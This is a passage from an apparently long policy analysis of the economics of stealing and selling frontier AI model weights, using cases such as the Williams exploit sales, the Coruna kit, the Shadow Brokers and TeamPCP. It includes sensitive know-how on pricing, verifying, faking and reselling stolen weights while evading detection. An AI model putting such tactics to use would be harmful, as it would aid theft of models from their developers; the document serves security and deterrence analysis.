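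We can estimate his break-even risk from these figures. Trenchant paid him more than $775,000 in 2024. At that rate, 87 months in prison cost him about $5.6 million in salary, and the forfeited $1.3 million brings the loss to $6.9 million. Adding the restitution raises it to $18.2 million, though he may never pay most of the restitution because he has no salary and few remaining assets. The table divides his gains from all eight sales by each of these losses.

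| Gain from the eight sales | Loss of $6.9 million | Loss of $18.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1.3 million received | 19% | 7% |
| $4 million promised | 58% | 22% |

The percentages are the break-even chances of being caught over the whole series of sales. If Williams expected to collect the full $4 million and never to pay the restitution, the sales made financial sense up to a 58% chance, or about 10% per sale. If he expected only what he is known to have received, the limit was 19%, or less than 3% per sale. Both estimates leave out prison, the end of his career and separation from his children, who have moved back to Australia. Any reasonable allowance for those would lower the percentages a lot.

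The same arithmetic gives one possible reason for a seller to continue during an investigation. By June 2025 Williams had already sold seven tools and could go to prison for those whatever he did next. An eighth sale added only some further risk of being caught and some further punishment. With $6.9 million at stake and $500,000 on offer, the sale was worthwhile if it raised his chance of being caught by less than about seven percentage points. With $18.2 million at stake, the limit was just under three. Prosecutors charged the eighth tool as a separate count, but his sentence was shorter than the maximum for the first count alone. There is no evidence that Williams reasoned this way. Still, a patron that threatens the heaviest possible punishment for a first sale would have trouble deterring a second, because it would add little to the punishment the contractor already faced.

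### Sanctions on the broker

On the day of the sentencing, the United States also imposed sanctions on the buyer, Operation Zero, and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. It sanctioned several associated people and firms too, including a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang behind ransomware attacks on American hospitals. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act for the first time, against Zelenyuk and two of the companies.

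These sanctions work like the ones on Yin and Zhou, and foreigners who do certain kinds of business with the targets risk being sanctioned themselves. The sanctions are unlikely to close a Russian company whose customers include the Russian government. One of the sanctioned firms is a United Arab Emirates company that Zelenyuk apparently set up to evade American sanctions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*.

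Sanctions could still reduce what a thief earns, because a broker that loses customers outside Russia has less reason to pay millions for a tool. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026), a study of the companies that connect makers of hacking tools with their customers, calls brokers and resellers essential to the trade and identifies their secrecy as a gap in current policy. Operation Zero published its price list, which made it easier to sanction than an unknown broker would be.

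### Why a well-paid executive did it

Williams told the court he had suffered from anxiety, burnout and years of depression, and that he was in financial difficulty. His wife and brother said he was supporting his family alone, travelling constantly and refusing to cut back. His lawyer said he had spent freely to make up for his absences from home.

Prosecutors answered that Trenchant had paid him more than $2.25 million during the years he was stealing from it. They said he spent about $1.3 million in that time on luxuries such as a Porsche, jewellery and more than $700,000 of holidays. They argued that any money troubles he had were caused by his taste for expensive things.

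The two accounts conflict less than either side suggested. A person can earn $775,000 a year and still feel short of money, particularly if his spending has grown faster than his pay. Depression may well have distorted his view of the danger, but it is a poor explanation for the sales themselves, which involved three years of negotiation with the broker he thought paid best. The letters were also pleas for a shorter sentence, and Williams acknowledged that his illness had not caused the crimes.

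The lawyer also argued that the tools were commercial products and not classified, that Williams had picked the ones he thought least likely to do harm, and that prosecutors could not prove he knew they would reach the Russian government. Prosecutors did not charge him with intending to help a foreign state. But Operation Zero's own advertising named the Russian government as a customer, so he must at least have known the tools could end up there. His claim to have chosen the less harmful tools may be sincere. A contractor could find similar excuses for selling weights, for instance that the model is already a year old or that the buyer only wants it for business.

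The case fits poorly with the theory that good pay keeps people loyal. Becker and Stigler's argument implies that Williams, with so much salary to lose, should have been among the least likely to steal. High pay can still deter other people, but it could have deterred Williams only if he thought he might really lose his job. A patron that pays well clearly still needs to check on the people it pays.

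### Where a patron would stand

The United States was a customer of Trenchant, the contractor that made the tools, which put it in something like a patron's position. But it had not hired anyone to steal them, so it could investigate with Trenchant's help, prosecute the seller in open court and announce the sentence as a warning to others. A state that had ordered the theft of a model's weights could hardly ask the developer for help, and a public trial would reveal the state's own part in the crime.

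Even the United States wanted some secrecy in this case, and a patron behind a theft of model weights would have more to hide. The government persuaded the judge to close part of the sentencing hearing so that Trenchant and the intelligence agencies could discuss the damage. In Insurance Journal (2025), one commentator worried that the leak might have exposed which government first bought particular exploits, and at what price.

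The patron might also be less sure of the culprit. Trenchant could recognise its own component on the market, and only its own people had access to the original. A patron that found a stolen model in someone else's hands would have to consider whether another group had stolen it from the same AI company. Its contractor would be the obvious suspect, but the obvious suspect at Trenchant, a developer in London, was the wrong one.

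Few cases like this are publicly known. The Insurance Journal article also quotes John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates spyware, on a 2018 case in which a former employee of the Israeli spyware company NSO Group allegedly stole source code and tried to sell it. Most earlier leaks from Western makers of hacking tools to other countries involved independent researchers selling their own work, often to friendly states such as Israel.

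Governments are unlikely to stop using private firms because of one disloyal executive. Uren (2025) points out in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* that many agencies need hacking tools but are too small to build them, and the larger agencies don't like to share theirs. He expected governments to keep buying but demand better vetting of staff. A patron that depends on outside hackers would probably do the same, even after one of them betrayed it.

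## The Coruna exploit kit and what happens after the first sale

Anyone who sells a copy of a stolen file gains a competitor, because the buyer can sell copies too. An iPhone hacking kit called Coruna spread in this or a similar way from targeted spying to ordinary theft. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) publicly disclosed the kit on 3 March 2026. The kit contains 23 exploits in five chains. In a chain, one exploit runs code inside the phone's browser, and others break out of the browser and take over iOS, the phone's operating system, so a victim only has to open a web page. Together, the chains cover the iOS versions released from September 2019 to December 2023.

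Google saw three groups use Coruna during 2025.

| When | User | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| February | Customer of an unnamed surveillance company | Carefully chosen targets |
| Summer | Suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users who visited hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of the year | Profit-seeking group operating from China | Anyone who opened its fake finance sites on a vulnerable iPhone |

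The group in China was after cryptocurrency and had no reason to be selective about its targets. An executive at iVerify, a mobile security company that also studied the kit, estimated that at least 42,000 phones were affected, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack*. The group also once carelessly released a test version that still contained the developers' internal names, which is how Google learned that the kit was called Coruna.

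Google says it is "unclear" how the kit changed hands but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. Nobody has published a contract or a price for any of the transfers. The order of the transfers is also uncertain, because a group can have a kit for months before anyone notices. One broker may have sold Coruna to all three users and been paid each time, or each user may have got it from the previous one, in which case the original seller was paid once.

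### Did Coruna come from Williams's employer?

The claim that Trenchant built Coruna rests mainly on two anonymous people. Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch article in which two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools said that Trenchant had developed the kit, at least in part. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of iVerify, reached a similar view from the code. He told CyberScoop that the comments in it reminded him of the inside jokes of American defence programmers. But he also called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). Comments in fluent English could equally point to Britain or Australia, and Trenchant grew out of two Australian firms.

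The Russian security company Kaspersky has tied Coruna to Operation Triangulation, a campaign it discovered in 2023 that had targeted the iPhones of dozens of its own employees. The Russian government blamed that campaign on the United States, and the US National Security Agency declined to comment. Kaspersky at first found the public evidence too weak to connect the two, because different programmers can exploit the same flaw. After examining Coruna's code, Kaspersky (2026) concluded that the same author had written the exploits both used against the core of the operating system. It did not name that author or a country. If Russia is right about Triangulation, the finding strengthens the case that Coruna is American in origin, but Russia is not a neutral source.

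Connecting the kit to Williams personally is harder still. Schneier calls TechCrunch's account of how the United States lost control of it "speculation". The dates fit. Kaspersky's *Coruna* places the newest code around December 2023, the month Williams agreed to sell a tool for $2 million, and the suspected Russian group had the kit by the summer of 2025. But prosecutors have never identified his tools, and Google saw a surveillance company's customer using part of Coruna before it saw the Russian group do so. Trenchant probably wrote at least some of Coruna, and Williams is a plausible but unproven source of the leak. If he was the source, he presumably earned nothing as it moved to further users, although Cole thinks the kit cost millions of dollars to develop.

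### Why a second sale earns so little

*Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) models what the first seller can expect in such a market. One seller has information worth the same amount, v, to each of several buyers. Pairs of people meet at random and bargain. If there were only one seller and one buyer, the seller would get a share w of the value, which the model sets at half or more. Anyone who buys the information can both use it and sell it, and nobody can make a binding promise not to sell it.

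Once two people have the information, its price falls towards zero as buyers and sellers meet more often. A seller who turns down a low offer may lose the sale, because the buyer may meet the other seller next, while a buyer who turns down a high price loses only a little time. This puts the buyer in a stronger bargaining position, even without meeting both sellers at once.

This also affects the first sale, because buyers who expect the price to collapse would rather buy second. If all of them can wait, even the first buyer will pay almost nothing. The seller does best by picking one buyer and refusing to deal with anyone else until that buyer has paid. The chosen buyer then gains nothing by waiting, so he pays wv, and everyone after him pays almost nothing.

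Suppose stolen weights are worth $4 million to each of three buyers, and buyer and seller split the value equally. The price for a single buyer is then $2 million, as in the first section's example. The table gives approximate payments to the original seller when people meet very often.

| Situation | First to get the file | Second | Third | Seller's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers cannot resell | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | $6 million |
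| Buyers can resell, and anyone may buy first | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Buyers can resell, and the seller picks who buys first | $2 million | $0 | $0 | $2 million |
| Buyers can resell, but two pay before release | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | $6 million |

The last row depends on the seller selling two tokens before releasing the file. The tokens have no value in themselves, but their owners do not have to buy the file first. The buyer without a token has to go first and pays $2 million. The other two can then get the file almost free from the seller or the first buyer. A token saves its owner nearly $2 million, so buyers will pay nearly that much for one, and the seller earns as much as if resale were impossible.

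A contractor would struggle to copy this scheme. Ali and colleagues assume that the seller really has the information, but a fraudster without the weights could collect the money for the tokens and disappear. Even Operation Zero, which had dealt with Williams for years, wanted to test his code before paying him. The buyers also have to know who has already paid, and a contractor hiding from his patron can hardly announce that. The scheme also brings in no money from buyers who arrive later.

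How far the price falls also depends on how fast the market moves. In the paper's simplest case, with two buyers and equal bargaining power, the price for the second buyer works out at

v / (2 + λ/r),

where λ is how many times a year any given pair can expect to meet, and r is the yearly rate at which people discount later gains. If λ/r is close to zero, the second buyer pays half the value, exactly as if resale were impossible. If it is 4, he pays a sixth, or about $670,000 for weights worth $4 million to him. If it is 100, he pays about $39,000.

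A market in stolen frontier weights would probably be slow, because the buyers would be few and secretive. The price of a second sale would then fall a long way, but not to zero. With the first section's 60% chance of payment and $0.2 million selling cost, a second sale at $670,000 would net about $0.2 million on average before any punishment. If punishment meant a $10 million loss, that sale would break even at a 2% risk of punishment, compared with 10% for the first sale. At $39,000, the second sale would not cover its selling cost. So a contractor has good reason to stop after one sale unless he can keep the first buyer from competing with him.

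### Buyers who keep the file and brokers who don't

When a contractor steals model weights for a patron, both of them hold the file before any disloyal sale. The contractor can still charge a high price because the patron wants the model for itself and has no plans to sell it. He can't count on his colleagues not to sell, and if two members of a hacking team each keep a copy and look for buyers, either can ruin the other's price.

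A buyer may have the same reason as the patron to keep the file to itself. Ali and colleagues leave out the harm a buyer suffers when others get the same information, but they cite earlier work by the economist Muto on how this harm can deter resale. An AI company that would lose $5 million of business if a rival got the same model will not sell a copy for $670,000. A government that wants a military or intelligence advantage might refuse to sell at almost any price.

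A broker doesn't run the AI model, so it loses nothing when others can. It only wants to sell the file, as many times as the price allows. In Ali and colleagues' economic model, where everyone can deal with everyone, resale earns so little that nobody buys information in order to resell it, so brokers should hardly exist. But real sellers can't reach every customer, as Yin apparently couldn't without Zhou, and a broker who is the only route to a customer can charge for the introduction.

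Another iPhone kit, DarkSword, also spread quickly among unconnected users. Several groups have used it since November 2025, including customers of a Turkish surveillance company, according to Help Net Security's *DarkSword*. The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna also adopted DarkSword, which led Google Threat Intelligence Group to compare the two cases. Researchers quoted in Security Affairs' *DarkSword emerges as powerful iOS exploit tool in global attacks* suspect there is a secondary market whose sellers hardly care how customers use what they buy.

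DarkSword's price eventually fell to zero. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *An Instagram ad was all it took* that researchers disclosed the kit in March 2026, and that a newer version was on GitHub, a code-sharing site, within a week. Antipov (2026) reports in *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп* that seven or eight independent groups were using the free code by August. This is weak support for the theory, in which the price falls because sellers undercut each other. DarkSword became free because somebody published it, apparently by accident, though anyone who holds a copy could make the same mistake.

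A contractor would therefore rather sell to someone who will keep the weights private. That buyer is likely to be a rival government or a foreign AI company. Selling to either would anger the contractor's patron far more than selling to a petty criminal, so the patron may punish him more heavily, even though the price is better.

### What a promise of exclusivity is worth

Some sellers charge more for an exclusive sale than for an ordinary one. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) reproduces an advertisement that offered a supposed iPhone exploit for $17,000 exclusively, or for $900 to $3,000 otherwise. Nobody has verified the offer, and it may well be a fraud, given that Operation Zero has advertised prices of at least $200,000 for some phone exploits. The gap between the two prices is more believable than the prices themselves. This seller would need between six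 and nineteen ordinary sales to match one exclusive sale.

Buyers of exploits want exclusivity partly because wide use gets an exploit noticed and blocked. Weights keep working however many people run them, so exclusivity matters only to a buyer who is competing with others who have them. A criminal who wants a model without the developer's restrictions might pay hardly anything extra for exclusivity, while a state trying to stay ahead of another state might pay a great deal, but only if it believed the seller's promise that no one else would get the weights.

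If a buyer thinks there is a chance q that the seller will keep his promise, a reasonable price is

qE + (1 − q)N,

where E is what truly exclusive weights are worth to that buyer in the deal and N is what shared weights are worth. With E at $2 million, N at $0.5 million and a 30% chance that the contractor is honest, the price is $0.95 million. In the first section's example this lowers the break-even risk from 10% to 3.7%. The 30% is invented.

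Exploit buyers are also more likely than buyers of weights to catch a seller who breaks this promise. Google could follow Coruna from one user to the next because each had to send the code to victims' phones, where researchers could capture it. Someone who runs stolen weights in a private data centre never has to send the file to anyone, so a buyer who paid for exclusive weights could go years without learning that a rival had them too.

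### Patches and newer models

An exploit stops working on a phone once its owner installs the right update. Coruna's developers dealt with this by adding a new browser exploit each time Apple blocked the previous one, and the kit's five browser exploits cover successive versions of iOS. In January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit, Apple fixed the last flaw these exploits relied on. By the time Google saw it, Apple had fixed every flaw in Coruna, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026), so all three groups were using exploits that no longer worked on fully updated iPhones.

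Old exploits remain useful because many people don't update their phones. A spy who wants a particular official's phone needs an exploit for whatever version that official has, but a thief looking for cryptocurrency can attack anyone who is behind on updates. This probably helps explain why the kit ended up with criminals. AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) describes a report in which criminals accounted for most detections of such iPhone spyware by late 2026.

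Coruna was still in use almost three years after its last known update. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) linked more than 480 advertising domains to one criminal operation that spread Coruna and three other kits between May and November 2026, targeting iPhones in over 47 countries. The operators had not written the kits. A comment in their files describes one of the other kits as filling the "post-Coruna gap", so they apparently needed something for phones that Coruna could no longer infect. WhatsApp plans to require people with vulnerable versions of iOS to update, which should further reduce the number of potential victims (The Hacker News, *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks*, 2026).

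Stolen weights lose value only when buyers can get something better, including free open-weight models. They lose it more gradually than an exploit does after a patch. An old model may still suit a buyer with one harmful task in mind, as Nevo observed, much as an old exploit is good enough for a thief.

Ageing also reduces how much resale lowers the price. A buyer who waits for a cheaper copy will get an older model. In Ali and colleagues' formula, this works like a higher r, which makes waiting less attractive and keeps up the price a second buyer will pay. A contractor whose weights age quickly may therefore get a little more from a second buyer if he sells soon.

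Delay also reduces his expected gain. Suppose he waits a year for suspicion to fade, and the price halves from $2 million to $1 million in that time. His expected gain, before counting any punishment, falls from $1 million to $0.4 million. He would lose $10 million if caught and punished, so waiting makes sense only if it lowers the chance of that by more than six percentage points. If the chance was already below 6%, he should sell at once or not at all.

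## Public auctions of stolen files, from the Shadow Brokers to Mistral

Williams sold his tools privately, to a broker who could test them. Other thieves have advertised stolen technical files online to anyone willing to pay. They appear to have earned very little, even when the files were genuine.

### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers claimed to have hacked the Equation Group, a team that researchers link to the US National Security Agency (NSA). IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers cancel auction of alleged stolen NSA cyberweapons* reported that the group gave away what it said was about 60% of the stolen files and offered the rest to the highest bidder. iTnews' *The Shadow Brokers call it quits, release free Windows hacks* reported that Cisco and several security companies had confirmed that many of the tools were genuine.

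Bidders in the auction had to send bitcoins up front, and the losers would not get them back, according to WGBH (2016). Fortune (2016) reported that the group said it would end the bidding whenever it chose. The group also promised to make more files public if it received 1 million bitcoins, then worth about $568 million and nearly a fifteenth of all the bitcoins in circulation.

Under these rules, sending a bid of b makes sense only if

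b < gwV,

where V is what the files are worth to the bidder if they are as good as advertised, g is the chance that they are, and w is the chance of winning. A government that valued the tools at $2 million, thought there was a 50% chance they were real and had a one in four chance of winning should have sent at most $250,000. Without a closing date, it could hardly even guess its chance of winning.

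Nobody sent anything close to that. According to Sophos' *No-one wants to buy the Shadow Brokers’ stolen NSA tools* (2016), the group had received about $24 when Fortune checked, and bids totalled 1.76 bitcoins, or $1,082, by the start of October. The group then tried other methods.

| From | Method | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Auction without refunds | Highest bid | $1,082 by early October |
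| October 2016 | Crowdfunding, with the files going to everyone | 10,000 bitcoins (about $6.4 million) | Far short of the target |
| December 2016 | Direct sale | 1,000 bitcoins (about $800,000) for everything | No known buyer |

SC Magazine suggested that the auction failed because only one bidder would win and the others would get no refunds. Crowdfunding avoided that problem, but everyone would get the tools, including people who had paid nothing. A government that wanted to use them secretly would be paying for a release that warned its targets. The direct sale had neither drawback and still found no known buyer, so the sale rules can't be the whole explanation.

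The sellers blamed disbelief, complaining that "peoples is not thinking auction is being real". Many observers thought it was a publicity stunt. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at Berkeley, told IBTimes UK that the auction was "a joke" meant to distract people, and that bitcoin was far too traceable for anyone to launder such a large sum. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. If they mainly wanted to embarrass the NSA, the amount they raised is poor evidence of what stolen hacking tools are worth. Their later price cuts suggest they wanted at least some money, but the cuts could also have been part of the stunt.

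In January 2017 the group announced that it was stopping because, in SecurityWeek's summary, continuing was too risky and brought few results. It released some Windows tools for free at the same time and gave away another batch in April. Bitcoinistor (2017) pointed out that the group could have earned more by selling the April exploits first.

In May, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue, one of the tools from the April release, to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments. NotPetya, a destructive program that the American and British governments blamed on Russia's military, used the same tool in June. The White House later put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. Microsoft had fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited in March, but many people had not installed the update.

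A low resale price therefore only partly protects a patron. It makes a sale less tempting, but a contractor who fails to find a buyer still has the file and may publish it out of spite or for attention. The patron would then lose its exclusive access to the model.

### Mistral's code for $25,000

TeamPCP, a criminal group that appeared in late 2025, hid malicious code in free software that programmers use and collected passwords and access keys from the people who installed it. Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) describes the group as a loose collection of people from several gangs, with a broker of stolen data among its close associates. In May 2026, one of its attacks reached software packages published by the French AI company Mistral.

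Within days, someone using TeamPCP's name was offering about 450 of Mistral's internal code repositories for $25,000, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*. The seller promised to sell to only one buyer and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought it within a week. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* adds that the price was negotiable and that Mistral itself could be the buyer.

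The archive was about 5 gigabytes and supposedly contained code for training, adjusting and running models. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so the archive could not have included any. A buyer might have learned something about Mistral's methods but would still have had to pay to train a model, which probably partly explains the low price.

Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces the attack to one developer's device and reports no effect on the company's wider infrastructure. Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May. In a statement quoted by TechRadar, it acknowledged that the attackers had got into a code management system but said they had not touched its core code, user data or research systems. It did not say whether the files on sale were genuine. Mistral's account may be right even if they were, since a company can have hundreds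 of repositories that it doesn't regard as core.

On 17 September a new advertisement appeared, titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code". Numerama's *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (2026) reported that Mistral denied any break-in. Amir's *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (2026) reported that the code closely resembled the material from May. Whether anyone bought the files in May is not publicly known. The original thieves may have been trying again, a buyer may have been reselling his copy, or someone else may have obtained the files and relabelled them. In any of these cases, a person who had paid in May to be the only buyer would have had a competitor four months later.

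TeamPCP made little money elsewhere too. *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) cites an estimate by Google researcher Austin Larsen that the group earned only tens of thousands of dollars from the credentials it stole. Its victims have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on repairs. The group also shared its data with other gangs, including ShinyHunters, for a percentage of any ransoms. ShinyHunters used the data for its own extortion, paid TeamPCP nothing and then publicly broke with it. A contractor who gives weights to a partner for a share of later sales could go unpaid in the same way.

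Australian police charged two alleged members on 26 August. One charge concerns criminal proceeds of $100,000 or more (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). That may conflict with Larsen's estimate, though the money could have come from other crimes, and the charges remain unproven.

The investigation is at least as relevant to a contractor as the poor earnings. An analyst from Mandiant, a Google security company, had been one of about a dozen people in TeamPCP's private chat since March, and could see the server where the group kept stolen credentials. Backups of stolen data also helped identify one suspect, because they were in a storage account linked to an email address he had used elsewhere. A contractor's hidden copy of a model's weights can also become evidence, and he has to keep it for as long as he hopes to sell it.

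### Did anyone pay for Mercor's data?

Mercor hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. On 31 March 2026 it confirmed a breach. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) links the breach to another of TeamPCP's attacks. When Mercor confirmed the breach, an extortion gang called Lapsus$ was already advertising the company's data. It is unclear how the gang got the data.

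Lapsus$ claimed to have about 4 terabytes of data, including 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database, but most of it was video interviews and identity documents, according to Hartman (2026) in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*. The reported price was $1 million for non-exclusive use. Mercor was paying its experts more than $1.5 million a day, according to Kannegieter in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, so the price equaled about 16 hours of their wages. He expected AI companies trying to catch up with the leaders, especially those in China, to want the data, but acknowledged that nobody outside knew how much of the useful training data the files contained.

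Nobody has publicly confirmed a payment. The gang removed Mercor from its website soon after the breach, and Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* guesses that the gang had found a buyer or that Mercor was negotiating. An anonymous article, *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, claims that the gang told its author Mercor had paid, and that it went on selling the data anyway. The only evidence is the word of criminals, passed on by someone unknown. This would be an odd boast for an extortion gang, because it gives future victims less reason to pay, but that isn't enough to make it credible.

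SOCRadar's automated tracker, *Ransomware Intelligence* (2026), lists the data as published on the gang's site on 31 May. If that is right, anyone who paid $1 million for the data in April got it two months before it became public.

The $25,000 for Mistral's code and the $1 million for Mercor's data are therefore only asking prices. They reflect what the sellers hoped to get or thought would frighten the victim, and the files may have sold for much less or not at all. Prices in public sales may also be misleadingly low. A thief with a good private buyer has no reason to advertise, so the files that reach a public forum may be the ones that private buyers have already turned down.

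None of these sellers was a known state contractor, either. A contractor would have a strong reason to avoid a public sale, because his patron can read the forums too, and an advertisement for a model the patron had recently paid him to steal would expose him almost at once. But some of the reasons buyers pay so little would also apply to a private sale.

### Why buyers offer so little

Kenneth Arrow described one of the difficulties of selling information in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer can't judge information until he has seen it, but once he has seen it he no longer needs to pay for it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. Inventors can get around it with patents and confidentiality agreements, which let them sue a customer who uses the idea without paying, but a thief doesn't have that option.

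Free samples help buyers only a little in judging stolen files. The Shadow Brokers' free files showed that they had real NSA tools, but a bidder still could not tell whether the remaining 40% was better or just leftovers. Lapsus$ published some of Mercor's internal messages and two videos, which suggested that the gang had been inside the company but did not show the quality of the training data, which an AI company would have wanted to know. TeamPCP included no samples in its advertisement and referred buyers to its earlier attacks. Sellers could have convinced more people by giving more away, but they would have had less left to sell.

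The victim of a theft can verify stolen data more easily than any other buyer. Mistral, for example, has the originals of its own code and could recognise a stolen file from a small excerpt. This may be one reason why thieves so often turn to extortion. A contractor could hardly extort a developer over weights he had stolen for a state, because contacting the developer would reveal a theft that the state wanted to keep secret.

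Fakes lower the price further. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) illustrates this with used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell for that little, so the average car on sale gets worse and the price falls again. In the worst case, nobody sells a good car, even though some people would gladly pay for one.

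The same thing could happen with stolen weights. Suppose a buyer would pay $2 million for weights he knew to be genuine and nothing for fakes. If half the offers are genuine, he will pay $1 million. As in the first section's example, selling costs $0.2 million and the seller has a 60% chance of being paid. If the risk of punishment is 5%, sellers with more to lose will need higher prices.

| Loss if punished | Lowest acceptable price | Share of offers that must be genuine |
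|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.42 million | 21% |
| $5 million | $0.75 million | 38% |
| $10 million | $1.17 million | 58% |
| $20 million | $2 million | 100% |

At a price of $1 million, a thief with $5 million to lose will sell, but a contractor with $10 million to lose won't. As sellers like the contractor leave, the share of fakes rises and the price falls, which drives out more genuine sellers. A fraudster with an empty file has little to lose and stays at any price. So a public market in frontier weights might consist mostly of fraudsters, plus a few real thieves who have little to lose or don't worry about losing it.

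The market for stolen data has plenty of fakes. After police arrested members of ShinyHunters in autumn 2026, two sets of impostors began using its name. According to ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026), one advertised data from companies such as Binance and Bank of America, most of it from old breaches and offered without proof. The other wanted $100,000 for data supposedly taken from Telegram. The security firm Cyble identified what it believes is the real group partly by digital signing keys that the group had used since 2020.

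A long-established name can therefore reassure buyers, but a contractor making a single secret sale doesn't have one, and he can't mention his best work without revealing who he is. A broker partly solves this problem because it can test the goods and has its own reputation with customers. That probably helps explain how Williams collected at least $1.3 million under a false name, while the Shadow Brokers had about $1,000 after six weeks, even though experts had publicly confirmed that their tools were genuine.

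### Promises that nobody can check

The seller of Mistral's code promised to supply only one buyer and threatened to give the files to everyone if no buyer appeared. The threat gave anyone who only wanted to read the code less reason to pay. Someone who could easily wait a week and thought the seller was 80% likely to follow through should have paid at most a fifth of what the code was worth to them. Only someone whom publication would hurt had a reason to hurry, most obviously Mistral, but possibly also a rival company hoping to keep Mistral's methods to itself.

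Neither could have been very sure that paying would leave no other copies, because the seller could not prove that he had kept none. He might not have known how many copies existed, since TeamPCP shared stolen data with other gangs and any of its members could have kept some. Partners who had not promised to give up their copies would have had no particular reason to do so.

A thief who gets paid also learns that the victim is willing to pay. According to the US Department of Justice, Connor Moucka, a Canadian, pleaded guilty to hacking and extortion after he and others used stolen logins in 2024 to reach the data of at least 165 customers of an American cloud company. An FBI official accused him of "re-extortion", which means demanding money again over data already used for extortion. A buyer of exclusive weights would be vulnerable to the same tactic. Having paid $2 million to keep the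 model from a rival, he might well pay another $500,000 if the seller claimed that the rival had made an offer.

A reputation for honesty could make such promises more believable if the seller expected to do enough business in future. An extortion gang has some reason to keep its word to one victim, because it needs the next one to trust it. A contractor who steals a frontier model once in his career has much less reason to keep his promises.

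### Testing a model with questions

Unlike a seller of most stolen files, a seller of model weights can show a buyer what they do without handing them over, by running the model and letting the buyer ask it questions. A few hundred answers show what the model can do but are no substitute for having it. This avoids much of Arrow's paradox, which is that buyers can't judge information without seeing it and have no need to pay once they have. A buyer of source code or hacking tools learns much less from watching someone else use them.

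Such a test could be worth a lot to the seller. A buyer who would pay $2 million for weights he knew were genuine will pay $0.6 million if he thinks there is a 30% chance that they are, and $1.6 million if a good demonstration raises that chance to 80%. With the first section's figures of a 60% chance of payment, a $0.2 million selling cost and a $10 million loss, the higher price raises the break-even risk from 1.6% to 7.6%.

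The demonstration can also be faked. A supposed thief without the weights could pass the buyer's questions to the developer's own paid service and send back the answers. Criminals already sell access to AI services, so this would take little effort. An unreleased model would be more convincing because nobody could rent it, but the buyer would have nothing to compare the answers with. A real demonstration also requires enough hardware to run a frontier model. Serving one customer takes far less hardware than running a commercial service, but a small hacking firm may not have even that much.

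Even a perfect test doesn't guarantee that the seller gets paid or that the buyer receives the file he tested. Asking the model questions also can't show whether somebody else has the same weights, because every copy of a model works equally well. A test should therefore raise the price most for buyers who only want to use the model, such as criminals, and less for a government that is paying to be the only one with it.

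## A. Q. Khan's resale of stolen centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole nuclear technology for his government and later spent well over a decade selling it to at least three others. A client would fear the same from a contractor with stolen model weights. Khan wasn't a contractor, though, because he ran a state laboratory and had offered Pakistan his help before anyone there asked for it.

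Khan stole the design of a centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to increase the share of the kind of uranium that works in reactors and bombs. One centrifuge achieves very little, so a plant needs thousands.

### From the Netherlands to Pakistan

In 1972 Khan joined a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and four months later Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Late that year he had 16 days of unsupervised access to advanced German designs, which Urenco's Dutch partner wanted him to translate. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers, according to Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*.

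The prime minister soon gave Khan his own laboratory, which first enriched uranium in 1978. A Dutch court convicted him of espionage in his absence, but he won an appeal in 1985 because he had never received a proper summons. American intelligence officials had twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could keep watching him.

In the mid-1980s Pakistan began to replace its first centrifuges with a faster model. This left Khan with a stock of old machines that Pakistan no longer needed, and he reportedly started ordering twice as many parts as the country needed. Pakistan had already paid to develop the stolen designs and build the supply network, so Khan could sell cheaply, as the contractor in the first section could.

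### Three customers and their payments

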